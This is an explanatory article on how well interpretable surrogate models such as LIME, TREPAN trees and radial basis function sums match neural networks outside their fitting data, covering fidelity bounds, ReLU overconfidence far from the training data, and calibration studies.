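# How well interpretable surrogate models match neural networks on inputs far from their fitting data

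## Surrogate models, fidelity and the data they are fitted on

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model fitted to imitate the outputs of a more complicated one, in this case a neural network. The network has anywhere from a few hundred to many billions of adjustable numbers, which individually mean very little to a person. The surrogate may be a decision tree with a dozen yes-or-no questions or a weighted sum of six features, and people read it as a description of the network. That description is accurate only where the two models agree. Their agreement is called fidelity, and it is always measured on a particular set of inputs, so a surrogate with high fidelity on one set may still match the network poorly on inputs of another kind.

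Below, f stands for the target network, the one that needs explaining, and g for the surrogate.

### Why people fit surrogates

In the mid-1990s paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, Craven and Shavlik gave two reasons for wanting a readable version of a network. Designers and users need to understand how a system reaches its decisions before they can be confident in it. The network may also have found a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed, and a readable model would reveal it. Their algorithm, TREPAN, treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on real and made-up inputs, records the predicted class for each, and fits a decision tree to the results. In their experiments, they limited the tree to 15 internal nodes so that a person could still follow it.

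Two decades later, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a small linear model around a single prediction. Its demonstrations show what an auditor hopes to get from a surrogate. In one, a support vector machine, not a neural network, sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always atheist ones. Its accuracy was 57.3% on religious and atheist web pages collected separately. In another test, the researchers trained an image classifier to call an animal a wolf whenever the picture contained snow. Ten of 27 graduate students trusted this classifier after seeing only its predictions, and three still did after seeing the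 explanations.

In both cases the explanation revealed model behaviour that would cause harm once the data changed, and the newsgroup classifier's held-out accuracy had not revealed it. Financial supervisors want the same kind of insight. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, describes guidance under which insurers could deploy complex AI systems provided they also used tools such as LIME. It also lists inaccuracy, instability and misleading explanations among the limits of such tools.

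Surrogates differ in how much of the network's behavior they imitate. A local surrogate, such as one produced by LIME, imitates the network around a single input. A global surrogate, such as a TREPAN tree, imitates it across the whole input space. A gated surrogate blends the outputs of several simple local models using weights, called gates, that depend on the input. For language models, researchers often train a replacement layer, a sparse component that stands in for one layer of the network and whose parts a person can sometimes interpret individually.

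### Measuring fidelity

Nobody needs to know the right answers to measure fidelity. It is enough to run the surrogate and the network on the same inputs and compare. Craven and Shavlik counted the share of test examples that the tree and the network put in the same class. When both models output probabilities, a finer measure is available, which Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, calls the fidelity loss:

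D_μ(g, f) = average of (g(x) − f(x))², over inputs x drawn from μ

If the network gives an input a probability of 0.9 and the surrogate gives it 0.7, that input contributes a squared difference of 0.04 to the average. A lower average is better, and zero means the two models agree on essentially every input μ can produce.

Burger distinguishes the fitting distribution, Q, which supplies the inputs for fitting the surrogate, from the evaluation distribution, μ, which covers the inputs on which someone measures or needs agreement. The two can be very different. LIME generates its fitting inputs by artificially varying one example, while a bank's auditor may care about next year's loan applicants. Held-out test inputs also come from Q, so they help detect a surrogate that has memorised its fitting sample but don't account for differences between Q and μ.

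Fidelity also differs from accuracy, which compares a model's predictions with the true outcomes. A surrogate can have perfect fidelity and still repeat all of the network's mistakes. On a heart-disease dataset, Craven and Shavlik's tree agreed with the network on 94.1% of test cases and gave the correct diagnosis in 81.8%, compared with 84.5% for the network. A conventional decision tree trained directly on the patient data was correct in 71.0%, so the surrogate was the more accurate of the two trees.

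A surrogate can match a network closely and still miss what makes the network more accurate than a simpler model. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, fitted linear surrogates to networks and scored them by R², the share of variation in one set of numbers that another set accounts for. On medical insurance costs, the surrogate matched the network with an R² of 0.92. Against the real costs, it scored only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear model fitted directly to the data.

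In a second experiment, on Californian house prices, fidelity and predictive accuracy diverged further. Eshbaugh trained on the middle 80% of the income range and then tested on the extremes. Fidelity was roughly 0.65 in both the middle and the top tenth, but the surrogate predicted prices clearly worse than the network in the middle and better than it in the top tenth. This improvement doesn't help an auditor who wants to know what the network does, because a surrogate that predicts better than the network describes it wrongly.

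### How a good average hides a bad region

The fidelity loss is an average, and averages can conceal a great deal. Suppose an auditor divides the inputs into regions A₁, A₂ and so on that do not overlap. The overall loss is then

D_μ = μ(A₁) · D₁ + μ(A₂) · D₂ + …

where μ(A₁) is the share of inputs that fall in the first region and D₁ is the loss within it. Take a surrogate with a loss of 0.002 on 95% of inputs and 0.2 on the remaining 5%. The total is 0.0119, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between the two probabilities (the square root of the loss). In the small region the typical gap is about 45 points, enough to turn many approvals into refusals. The total is correct, but anyone who reads it as a statement about the 5% will be badly wrong.

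The small region can be the one that matters. In one of Burger's experiments with local surrogates, the area closest to the input being explained contained 4.3% of the evaluation samples, and the loss there was about twice the overall loss.

TREPAN grows its tree by expanding the branch with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at that branch. This is a sensible way to raise overall fidelity with few splits, but it favors common inputs over rare ones. A branch with 40% of the inputs and 95% fidelity (a value of 0.02) is expanded before one with 1% of the inputs and 50% fidelity (0.005). If the tree reaches its size limit first, the rarer branch is never refined.

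### What a fitting score guarantees elsewhere

An auditor usually has a score under Q and wants to know something about μ. A simple inequality connects them. Suppose that μ never gives any input more than w times the weight that Q gives it. Then, writing the averages as sums over inputs,

D_μ = Σ μ(x) · (g(x) − f(x))² ≤ Σ w · Q(x) · (g(x) − f(x))² = w · D_Q

For continuous inputs, integrals replace the sums and nothing else changes. With a fitting loss of 0.01 and w = 5, the loss under μ is at most 0.05, so the typical gap could grow from 10 percentage points to about 22.

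That limit assumes that the surrogate's errors sit exactly where μ puts its extra weight. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, proved that ordinary least-squares fitting can produce this situation. They built a case with two candidate models. One has a small error spread evenly over all inputs. The other is perfect nearly everywhere and has all its error in the region where the new distribution puts more weight. The second model scores slightly better on the training distribution, so least squares selects it, and no amount of extra data changes the choice. Their analysis requires the function being approximated to stay the same while the inputs shift. This condition holds for a surrogate because the network is a fixed function until somebody retrains it.

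The same inequality applies to a single group of inputs. If the group makes up a share q of the fitting data, its average loss can be as high as D_Q/q. With D_Q = 0.01, a group that makes up 5% of the data could have an average loss of 0.2. For a group that makes up 1%, the limit is 1, which is the largest possible squared gap between two probabilities, so the inequality gives no useful limit.

All this assumes that Q gives at least some weight to every input that μ can produce. The inputs to which Q gives weight form its support. Suppose that a share m of the inputs under μ falls outside it. On those inputs the fitting data impose no limit whatever, and the only one left is that two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. Keeping w as the limit inside the support, the bound becomes

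D_μ ≤ w · D_Q + m

With the same numbers as before and m = 0.2, meaning that one input in five is outside the support, the limit on the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.25. A surrogate that outputs 0.5 for every input also has a loss of at most 0.25, so an excellent fitting score guarantees no tighter limit than this constant does. For outputs with no natural upper bound, such as prices, the loss has no finite limit.

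The fitting score does not guarantee how well the surrogate matches the network on inputs outside the support of the fitting data. The surrogate may still match the network well there, but whether it does depends on the shapes of the two functions.

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives a small example of how far agreement can fall outside the fitting data. Two features always rise and fall together in the fitting data, and the support of Q is a single line in the plane. The black-box model outputs 1 when the second feature is at least zero, and the surrogate outputs 1 when the first one is. They agree perfectly on this data, even though the surrogate uses a feature that the model ignores. If the two features instead vary independently, each positive half the time, practically every new input lies off the line and the models agree on only half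 the inputs.

Fidelity usually falls less than this on real data. Lakkaraju and colleagues fitted explanations of a five-layer network to one group of people, such as defendants in one state's courts, and tested them on a similar group from elsewhere. LIME's fidelity on the bail data fell from 0.79 to 0.64. Across three datasets and three established methods, fidelity fell by 12% to 23% of its starting value. With their own method, which fits the surrogate against the worst of a range of small input shifts, it fell by between 0% and about 7%.

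### Silent failure

A silent failure is a loss of fidelity that shows up in neither the surrogate's output nor its reported fidelity score. Marton, Lüdtke and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining neural networks without access to training data*, give an example involving a network that predicts whether credit card clients in Taiwan will default. In their hypothetical scenario, an outside examiner can query the network but, for privacy reasons, cannot see the client records. The examiner therefore generates 10,000 artificial clients, queries the network on each, and fits a decision tree to the predictions.

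The tree's fidelity was 82.7% on the artificial clients but 25.3% on the real ones, below the 50% expected from random guessing. Its first split tested whether a past monthly payment had exceeded 373,000, which was true of 6 of the 30,000 real clients. Nearly all the others ended up in one leaf marked "default", although about 78% of the clients did not default. A credit officer might have found the rule odd, but the tree's outputs were ordinary class labels, and the only score the examiner could calculate looked good. Marton and colleagues point out that nobody could have identified the problem without the real data.

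Some surrogate failures are easy to detect. A surrogate may return no answer, or score low on fidelity when tested on the inputs where it will be used. A linear surrogate may also return an impossible probability, such as 1.3. A logistic surrogate can be just as wrong, but the error is harder to notice because its outputs always fall between 0 and 1.

Research in a neighbouring field shows how much it helps when a method can decline to answer. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods that attach error ranges to engineering predictions. The ranges should contain the true value 95% of the time. Eleven of the methods always return a finite range. Under conditions with little or no representation in the training data, such as concrete older than any specimen in the training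 set, their ranges contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average, and nothing in the output marked the change. The remaining method compares each new input with its calibration data and declines to give a finite range when those data offer too little support. It declined on 85% of the inputs, which greatly limits its use but at least shows the user which answers are missing. Even so, on the few old concrete specimens for which it did give a finite range, the range contained the true value only 67% of the time.

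## How ReLU networks behave far from their training data

How well a surrogate matches a neural network beyond its fitting data depends partly on how the network itself behaves there. In a ReLU network, each unit passes on a positive input unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. Far enough from the training data, the network's output changes linearly in every direction, and a ReLU classifier nearly always becomes almost certain of its answer. However, many image and text networks drift towards one fixed prediction as their inputs become less familiar.

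### Linear pieces

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the pattern of units that are on (positive input) or off (negative input) for a given x. While that pattern stays the same, every active unit passes its input through and every inactive unit contributes zero. The network then does nothing but multiply by fixed weights and add fixed constants, layer after layer, and the result is a linear function plus a constant:

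f(x) = Vx + a

Here V is a table of slopes with one row per output, and a is a list of constants. The inputs that share a pattern form a linear region. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns, so the number of regions is finite, though it may be enormous. The regions have flat sides and are convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. Convolutional layers, skip connections and pooling preserve this structure.

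The training data determine where a ReLU network places its bends, which are the boundaries between its linear regions. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks with 12 hidden units to reproduce x² between −3 and 3. A network trained on 5 points used 10 bends and had an error of 0.399. With 150 points, it used 12 bends and the error fell to 0.052, mostly because the bends were better placed. Beyond the last training point, no data determine where bends go, and the outermost linear pieces extend indefinitely.

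As α grows, the points αx trace a ray from the origin through the input x. Hein and colleagues proved that this ray eventually enters one region and stays there. A ray that leaves a convex region can't return, because the stretch in between would also have to belong to the region. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray crosses finitely many boundaries. After the last crossing, a single V and a single a describe the network along the rest of the ray.

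### Why confidence rises along a ray

A classifier computes one score per class, the logit, and converts the logits f₁, f₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function, exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_r). Its confidence is the largest of these probabilities. Theorem 3.1 of Hein and colleagues concerns what happens to it along the ray:

Within each linear region, a ReLU network computes its class scores as Vx + a, where the matrix V has one row per class and both V and a depend on the region. If V has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every input x there is a class k whose predicted probability at αx tends to 1 as α grows without limit.

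Each row of V holds the slopes of one class's logit. If two rows are identical, the two logits differ by a constant throughout the region. Hein and colleagues consider this very unlikely in a normally trained network. The clearest exception is a region where every unit of the last hidden layer is off, so all the slopes are zero and the network's output is constant. The phrase "almost every" excludes the rare directions in which the two largest logits rise at exactly the same rate.

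The proof takes a few lines. In the final region, the logit of class k at αx is α(v_k · x) + a_k, where v_k is the k-th row of V. Let k* be the class for which v_k · x is largest. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(f_k*) gives

P(k*) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(α(v_l − v_k*) · x + a_l − a_k*)), summed over the other classes l

Every (v_l − v_k*) · x is negative, so each term in the sum shrinks towards zero as α grows, and the probability approaches 1. The constants only affect how large α must be for the probability to get close to 1.

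A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show how ReLU networks behave far from their training data. Let the hidden units be h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, 3 − x), and let the logits be h₂ for class A and 0.5 · h₁ for class B. Suppose all the training data lie between 0 and 4. Between 0 and 3, both units are on, and B's logit minus A's is 1.5x − 3. Above 3, the second unit is off, and the difference is 0.5x.

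| x | Lead of B over A | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | A | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0 | tie | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.5 | B | 0.82 |
| 6 | 3 | B | 0.95 |
| 10 | 5 | B | 0.993 |
| 20 | 10 | B | 0.99995 |

The network is most certain at an input of 20, although no training example lies near it. A surrogate that returned a probability of 0.5 there would add a squared difference of almost 0.25 to the fidelity loss. Hein and colleagues also proved that networks built from radial basis functions, by contrast, return nearly equal class probabilities far from their data.

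In practice, the necessary scaling can be small. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise and multiplied the pixel values until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), 8.1 for one trained on small photographs (CIFAR-10), and 28.1 for one trained on photographed house numbers (SVHN). The theorem requires an unbounded input space, and most of the scaled images were invalid because their pixels exceeded the maximum brightness. But when the researchers moved the pixels back into the valid range, the ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

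*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (Hoffmann and Klein, 2026) extends the theorem to cases where only some of the inputs are scaled up. The unscaled inputs contribute a fixed amount to each first-layer unit, so they can be treated as a constant, leaving a smaller ReLU network whose inputs are all scaled. In the paper's example, a patient with scans and test scores from 2005 to 2008 wants a prediction in 2025. The scan may look ordinary, but the date is far outside the data and can push nearly all the probability onto one disease stage. The argument requires the logits to respond differently to the scaled inputs, so scaling a feature that the network ignores has no such effect. For tabular data, the extension means that one extreme value in an otherwise typical row can push nearly all the probability onto one class.

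### How soon the network becomes linear

Because a ReLU network has finitely many linear regions, its output along any straight line away from the data eventually becomes linear, though possibly only very far out. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved a result about how quickly this happens. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent on squared error in the "neural tangent kernel" (NTK) regime. This is an idealisation in which the network is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and learns in infinitesimally small steps. Training is then equivalent to kernel regression, a simpler method whose predictions researchers can analyse exactly.

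Take a direction v and a point tv on the ray in that direction. As t grows,

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β_v · h, for any step h > 0

where the slope β_v depends on the training data and on the direction. The slope at distance t comes within ε of its final value once t is of order 1/ε, which is the O(1/t) rate. Halving the permitted error in the slope therefore takes about twice the distance. Real networks are neither infinitely wide nor limited to two layers, but in experiments with various depths, widths and learning rates Xu and colleagues found the same pattern close to the data. Straight lines fitted to the networks' predictions outside the training range always had an R² above 0.99.

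A ReLU network therefore extrapolates a relationship correctly only if that relationship is nearly straight along rays from the origin. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions successfully when the training data covered all directions, but did much worse when one feature was constant in training or several features had only one sign.

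Fidelity measures how closely a surrogate matches the network, even where the network departs from the true function. Suppose a ReLU network has learned x² on the range from −3 to 3. Its slope at the right-hand edge is about 6, so beyond 3 it returns roughly 6x − 9, as Rocha and colleagues calculate. Inside the range, the formula x² would be a readable and nearly perfect surrogate. But at x = 6 the formula returns 36 and the network about 27, and at x = 10 they differ by about 49.

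Straight-line growth is not unique to ReLU networks. Rocha and colleagues also tested a network of 64 GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. A GELU unit levels off on only one side, but the network grew without limit on both sides because some of its units had positive input weights and others had negative ones. A network of sigmoid units, which level off in both directions, flattened out at about 20 and 23.

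### Networks that drift towards a constant

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) reported nearly the opposite in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*. As inputs became less like the training data, their networks' predictions approached what they call the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that gives the lowest training loss when the input is ignored. For a classifier, this equals the class frequencies in the training data, such as 10% for each of ten equally common classes. For a network trained on squared error, it is the average target value.

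The researchers trained convolutional networks on images and a small transformer on text, using eight datasets and three loss functions. They tested the networks under nine shifts, most of them natural. The shifted inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches of objects, skin images from patients in other countries, blurred faces and Amazon reviews by different users. To measure how unfamiliar these inputs were, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell them from the training inputs. A score of 0.5 meant that the classifier could not separate the two sets, and a score of 1 meant that it separated them perfectly. The higher the score, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant, across loss functions, architectures and types of shift.

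The evidence from the Amazon reviews is weaker than the rest. To make the shift larger, Kang and colleagues kept only the reviews that the model misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone would move the average prediction towards the constant.

The researchers' explanation is that the later layers of a trained network respond strongly only to the narrow set of internal patterns that the training data produce. An unfamiliar image produces patterns that fit the weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. In networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the signal in the later layers shrank as the researchers rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. When they set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output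 was close to the optimal constant.

Adversarial images, which an algorithm alters to mislead the classifier, were an exception. They produced larger internal signals than ordinary digits and moved predictions away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effects in a network that estimates age. Kang and colleagues suspect that this network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, because its age estimates rose with the noise.

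Two later papers derive similar limits for other kinds of model. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) shows that, under an idealised assumption, a tabular foundation model (a network pretrained to make predictions on new tables) gives the same prediction for every input far enough from its data. It presents this as the end point of a trend, which no experiment reaches. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) derives that, late in training and with a penalty on large weights, a network's internal representations of inputs from unfamiliar classes move towards zero, which leaves the classifier maximally uncertain.

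### How both findings can hold

The formula for a single linear region, which gives logits of αVx + a at αx, is consistent with both results. Kang and colleagues observed unfamiliar inputs for which Vx is small, so the constants in a dominate. Hein and colleagues let α grow without limit, so even a tiny Vx eventually dominates, provided that it differs between classes. Suppose that one class leads another by 0.2α + 0.1 on an unfamiliar image. The confidence is 0.57 at α = 1 and above 0.9999 at α = 50, in the same region.

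Pixel values have a maximum, so an image classifier in ordinary use never gets as far along the ray as an image fifty times brighter than white. Tabular features such as a person's income or the time since their last check-up have no such limit. A tabular network without safeguards is therefore more exposed to the behaviour that Hein and colleagues describe, while an image classifier is more exposed to the drift that Kang and colleagues found.

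Hein and colleagues found that their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on its own test images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on noise. Confidence fell on the unfamiliar inputs but stayed far above 0.1, the value for an even split between ten classes. When they searched near each noise image for the variant that gave the highest confidence, the average rose to 1.000. So confidence may fall only slightly on unfamiliar inputs, and the change depends on the direction in which an input departs from the data.

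A network's behaviour far from its training data also depends on its architecture. Many current networks contain layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved for infinitely wide networks that a single such layer keeps the expected output bounded however far away the input is. Without one, the output grows without limit for some training sets. They also trained small networks on proteins below a certain surface area and tested them on larger ones. The networks with layer normalisation reached an R² of 0.50, against 0.31 for those without, although both kinds did about equally well on small proteins. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds. They also showed that a network with layer normalisation can have other weights that fit the training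 data equally well but produce unbounded outputs.

Bounding a network's logits prevents very high confidence only if the bound is low. In the two-class example above, a logit lead of 10 already gives a probability of 99.995%.

A surrogate has to keep rising at the right slope to match one network and flatten at the right level to match another, and its fitting data may not show which case applies. Rocha and colleagues consider the flattening network more dangerous in some respects, because a plausible middling value arouses less suspicion than an extreme one. The same reasoning applies to a surrogate that flattens when its network does not.

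### Remedies for overconfidence

Dividing all logits by a constant, a common correction called temperature scaling, can't prevent the confidence from reaching 1, because the gap between the largest logit and the others still grows. Hein and colleagues instead changed the training by making half of each batch noise images, on which the network had to give all classes equal probability. In a stronger version, an algorithm first altered each noise image to make the network as confident as possible. This version cut the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on such altered noise from 1.000 to 0.112 without hurting its accuracy on real images. Multiplying the input by a large enough factor still produced high confidence. The median factor needed for 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for this network, but stayed at 9.9 for one trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes.

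Training on real but unrelated images has the same weakness. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) multiplied random images by 10,000 and gave them to a CIFAR-10 network trained this way. At a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of genuine test images, the network also accepted all of the scaled images.

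Rashid and colleagues add an extra class that stands for "none of the above". Its logit is a positively weighted sum of the squares of the network's last hidden values. The ordinary logits grow only in proportion to those values, so the extra logit eventually overtakes them. If the two-class network above had an extra logit of 0.01 · h₁², it would pass class B at x = 50. At x = 20, class B would still lead by 10 to 4, so the proof applies only to inputs that are far enough away. For nearer inputs, the method relies on training the extra class with unrelated images. Rashid and colleagues report that it accepted none of the scaled images on any of five datasets. On realistic unfamiliar images, the share that a CIFAR-10 network wrongly accepted fell from 51.1% to 6.0%.

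A Bayesian last layer replaces the single set of final weights with a range of plausible ones and averages their predictions. Far from the data, each set of weights gives some class a probability near 1, but not always the same class. In the example, the slope of class B's lead is 0.5. If that slope is uncertain with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 84% of the plausible slopes are positive, and the averaged confidence levels off near 0.84 instead of 1. Hoffmann and Klein used such a layer for their disease predictions, which took one or two seconds per patient. They set the width of the range partly with data from the later period, which a model's users may not have. Rashid and colleagues note that these methods do not guarantee the best possible confidence far from the data, and 0.84 is still high for an input unlike anything in training.

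All of these remedies alter the target network, so a surrogate fitted beforehand describes a network that is no longer in use.

### Whether newer networks are still overconfident

Hein and colleagues measured small image classifiers from the late 2010s. More recent studies use a milder test, checking whether confidence matches accuracy on realistic shifted data. A well-calibrated classifier is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%, and calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

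Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three older image models with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) on the ImageNet photographs and 97 shifted versions of them. The newer models were underconfident on ordinary ImageNet images. On a newly collected test set, their calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while that of the older models rose by 0.016 to 0.051. The newer models improved partly because shifts raised confidence relative to accuracy in both generations, which offset the newer models' initial underconfidence. Recalibrating on ordinary images removed that underconfidence. For EVA under the most severe image corruptions, recalibrating with temperature scaling left the calibration error 0.034 higher than no recalibration. On four medical datasets, a model's type mattered more than its generation, and convolutional networks were better calibrated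 than transformers.

In a larger comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) also found a benefit from pretraining. They trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks, including mammography and wildlife photographs, with shifts such as a new scanner or a new location. Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch. Adding a few unrelated images to the recalibration data also improved the calibration of single models, though gains under shift often came with worse calibration on unshifted data.

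In language models, the problem has shrunk but not disappeared. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models to give calibrated confidence before and after they reason about a question. Calibration also improved on two sets of questions unlike the mathematics problems used in training, but gaps between confidence and accuracy remained.

None of these three studies scales its inputs without limit, so their results don't contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues. The theorem holds for any classifier that meets its conditions, including a plain ReLU network trained on a bank's tabular data.

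## A radial basis function surrogate of a ReLU classifier

The value of a radial basis function (RBF) depends only on the distance r between an input and a fixed point, the centre. The best-known example is the Gaussian bump, exp(−γr²), which equals 1 at the centre and falls towards zero in every direction. A larger γ makes the bump narrower. An RBF surrogate is a weighted sum of these bumps, and people can read it as a list of reference inputs, each with a weight that raises or lowers a class's score for nearby inputs.

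As an input moves away from all the centres, every basis function approaches zero, so the surrogate's scores also approach zero, while a ReLU classifier's scores usually keep growing.

Broomhead and Lowe (1988), in *Radial Basis Functions, Multi-Variable Functional Interpolation and Adaptive Networks*, presented sums of this kind as a type of neural network. Once the centres and the shape of the bump are fixed, the formula is linear in the weights, so the best weights can be found with linear algebra, with no danger of stopping at a poor local solution. They also allowed an optional constant for each output, and fewer centres than data points, which helps keep a surrogate short enough to read.

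### Five bumps fitted to a small network

The two-class network described earlier is small enough to fit by hand. Its input is a single number x, and the lead of class B's logit over class A's is 1.5x − 3 between 0 and 3, and 0.5x above 3. A weighted sum of Gaussian bumps with γ = 1, centered at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, equals the network's lead at each center when the weights are −2.85, −0.40, −0.19, 0.97 and 1.65, respectively.

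The table compares this surrogate with two alternatives fitted to the same five values. One adds a constant to the bumps. The other is a cubic spline, which replaces each bump with a multiple of r³ and adds a straight line. Each entry is the probability of class B.

| x | Network | Bumps | Bumps plus constant | Cubic spline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
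| 6 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.997 |

Halfway between neighbouring fitting points, all three surrogates are within about 3 percentage points of the network. An auditor who tested them only between 0 and 4 would have little reason to prefer one. Two units outside that range, the surrogate made of plain bumps reproduces almost none of the network's confidence.

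Counting matching class labels, the cruder measure of fidelity that Craven and Shavlik used, would miss this. The surrogate without a constant still very slightly favours B at x = 20, so its labels would match the network's perfectly. The surrogate with a constant has a constant of −0.26, which favours A, and it predicts the wrong label, A, from about x = 5.4 onwards, while the network's confidence in B keeps rising.

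The surrogate's slope is also misleading. At x = 5, the sum of bumps falls towards zero by 1.28 per unit, while the network's lead rises by 0.5 per unit. Anyone who used the surrogate to find out how a higher x affects the decision would get the direction wrong. Further out, the surrogate's slope is nearly zero, as though x had no effect on the network.

### Why the surrogate returns to equal probabilities

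Theorem 3.2 of Hein and colleagues gives the distance at which a sum of Gaussian bumps becomes uninformative. Suppose that there are K classes and that the logit of class k is

g_k(x) = Σ w_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²), summed over the centres x_l

Let r be the distance from x to the nearest centre. For any two classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights over all centres, and let α be the largest such total. (This α is unrelated to the scaling factor in the theorem about ReLU networks.) The theorem is then:

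If r² ≥ (1/γ) · log(α / log(1 + Kε)), every class has a probability between 1/K − ε and 1/K + ε.

The proof starts with the gap between two logits. No bump can exceed exp(−γr²), because no centre is closer than r. For any classes i and k,

|g_i(x) − g_k(x)| ≤ Σ |w_il − w_kl| · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²) ≤ α · exp(−γr²) ≤ log(1 + Kε)

The last step is the theorem's condition on r, rearranged. The softmax probability of class k is

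P(k) = 1 / Σ exp(g_i(x) − g_k(x)), summed over all K classes i

Each term in this sum lies between 1/(1 + Kε) and 1 + Kε. The probability is therefore at most (1 + Kε)/K, which equals 1/K + ε. It is at least 1/(K(1 + Kε)), which is at least 1/K − ε because (1 − Kε)(1 + Kε) = 1 − K²ε² ≤ 1.

Hein and colleagues stated the theorem for RBF networks trained on labelled data with cross-entropy loss, but the proof uses only the form of the function. The same limit therefore applies to an RBF model fitted to a network's logits, whatever the fitting method and wherever the centres are.

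With ten classes, γ = 1, α = 10 and ε = 0.01, log(1 + Kε) = log 1.1 ≈ 0.0953, and the threshold distance is √(log(10/0.0953)) ≈ 2.16. Beyond that distance from every centre, the surrogate gives each class a probability between 0.09 and 0.11. The ReLU network's confidence usually tends to 1, so the squared gap on the class the network predicts tends to (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. If 5% of the inputs under the evaluation distribution lie this far out, they add about 0.04 to the fidelity loss for that class.

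The surrogate goes from confident to uninformative over a short distance. With the same numbers, its confidence is at most 0.81 at a distance of 1 from the nearest centre, 0.24 at 1.5 and 0.12 at 2. Larger weights extend this range only slightly, because the threshold depends on α through a logarithm. Raising α from 10 to 1,000 moves the threshold only from 2.16 to 3.04.

The width of the bumps matters much more. The threshold is proportional to 1/√γ, so γ = 0.01 moves it to 21.6. With many features, narrow bumps fail even on inputs from the fitting distribution. If a dataset has 20 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, two random inputs are typically about 6.3 apart, so at γ = 1 most new inputs would be far from every centre. A test on held-out data would reveal this problem, and the usual response is to widen the bumps.

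A constant changes the value to which the surrogate returns. If class k has the constant b_k, its probability far away tends to

q_k = exp(b_k) / Σ exp(b_i)

and under the theorem's condition on r it is within a factor of 1 + Kε of q_k. For ten classes with one constant at 3 and the others at 0, the surrogate settles at a confidence of 0.69 for the favoured class, for every distant input and in every direction. This can happen to be right: a surrogate whose constants reproduce the class frequencies would match the drifting networks that Kang and colleagues studied.

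### What interpolation theory guarantees

Mathematicians have a detailed theory of the error an RBF model makes between and beyond its data points. It covers interpolation, where the model s equals the target function f at every fitting point. *Mapping for Approximation* (De Marchi, 2026) sets out the theory's three main ingredients: the fill distance, the native space and the power function.

The fill distance is the largest distance from any point in the region of interest to its nearest fitting point. In the example above, it is 0.5 for the region from 0 to 4. If the auditor extends the region to 10, the fill distance rises to 6, although the surrogate and its data have not changed.

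A kernel K(x, y) gives the value at x of the bump centred at y. Every kernel has a native space, which contains the weighted sums of its bumps and the limits of such sums. Each function f in the space has a norm ‖f‖, which measures how large and irregular f is, in a sense that depends on the kernel. A single Gaussian bump has a norm of 1. For a sum of bumps with weights c_i and centres x_i, the squared norm is the sum of c_i · c_j · K(x_i, x_j) over all i and j.

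The power function, P(x), depends on the positions of the fitting points:

P(x)² = K(x, x) − b(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ b(x)

Here b(x) lists the kernel values between x and each centre, and the matrix A holds those between the centres themselves. For every function f in the native space,

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) · ‖f‖

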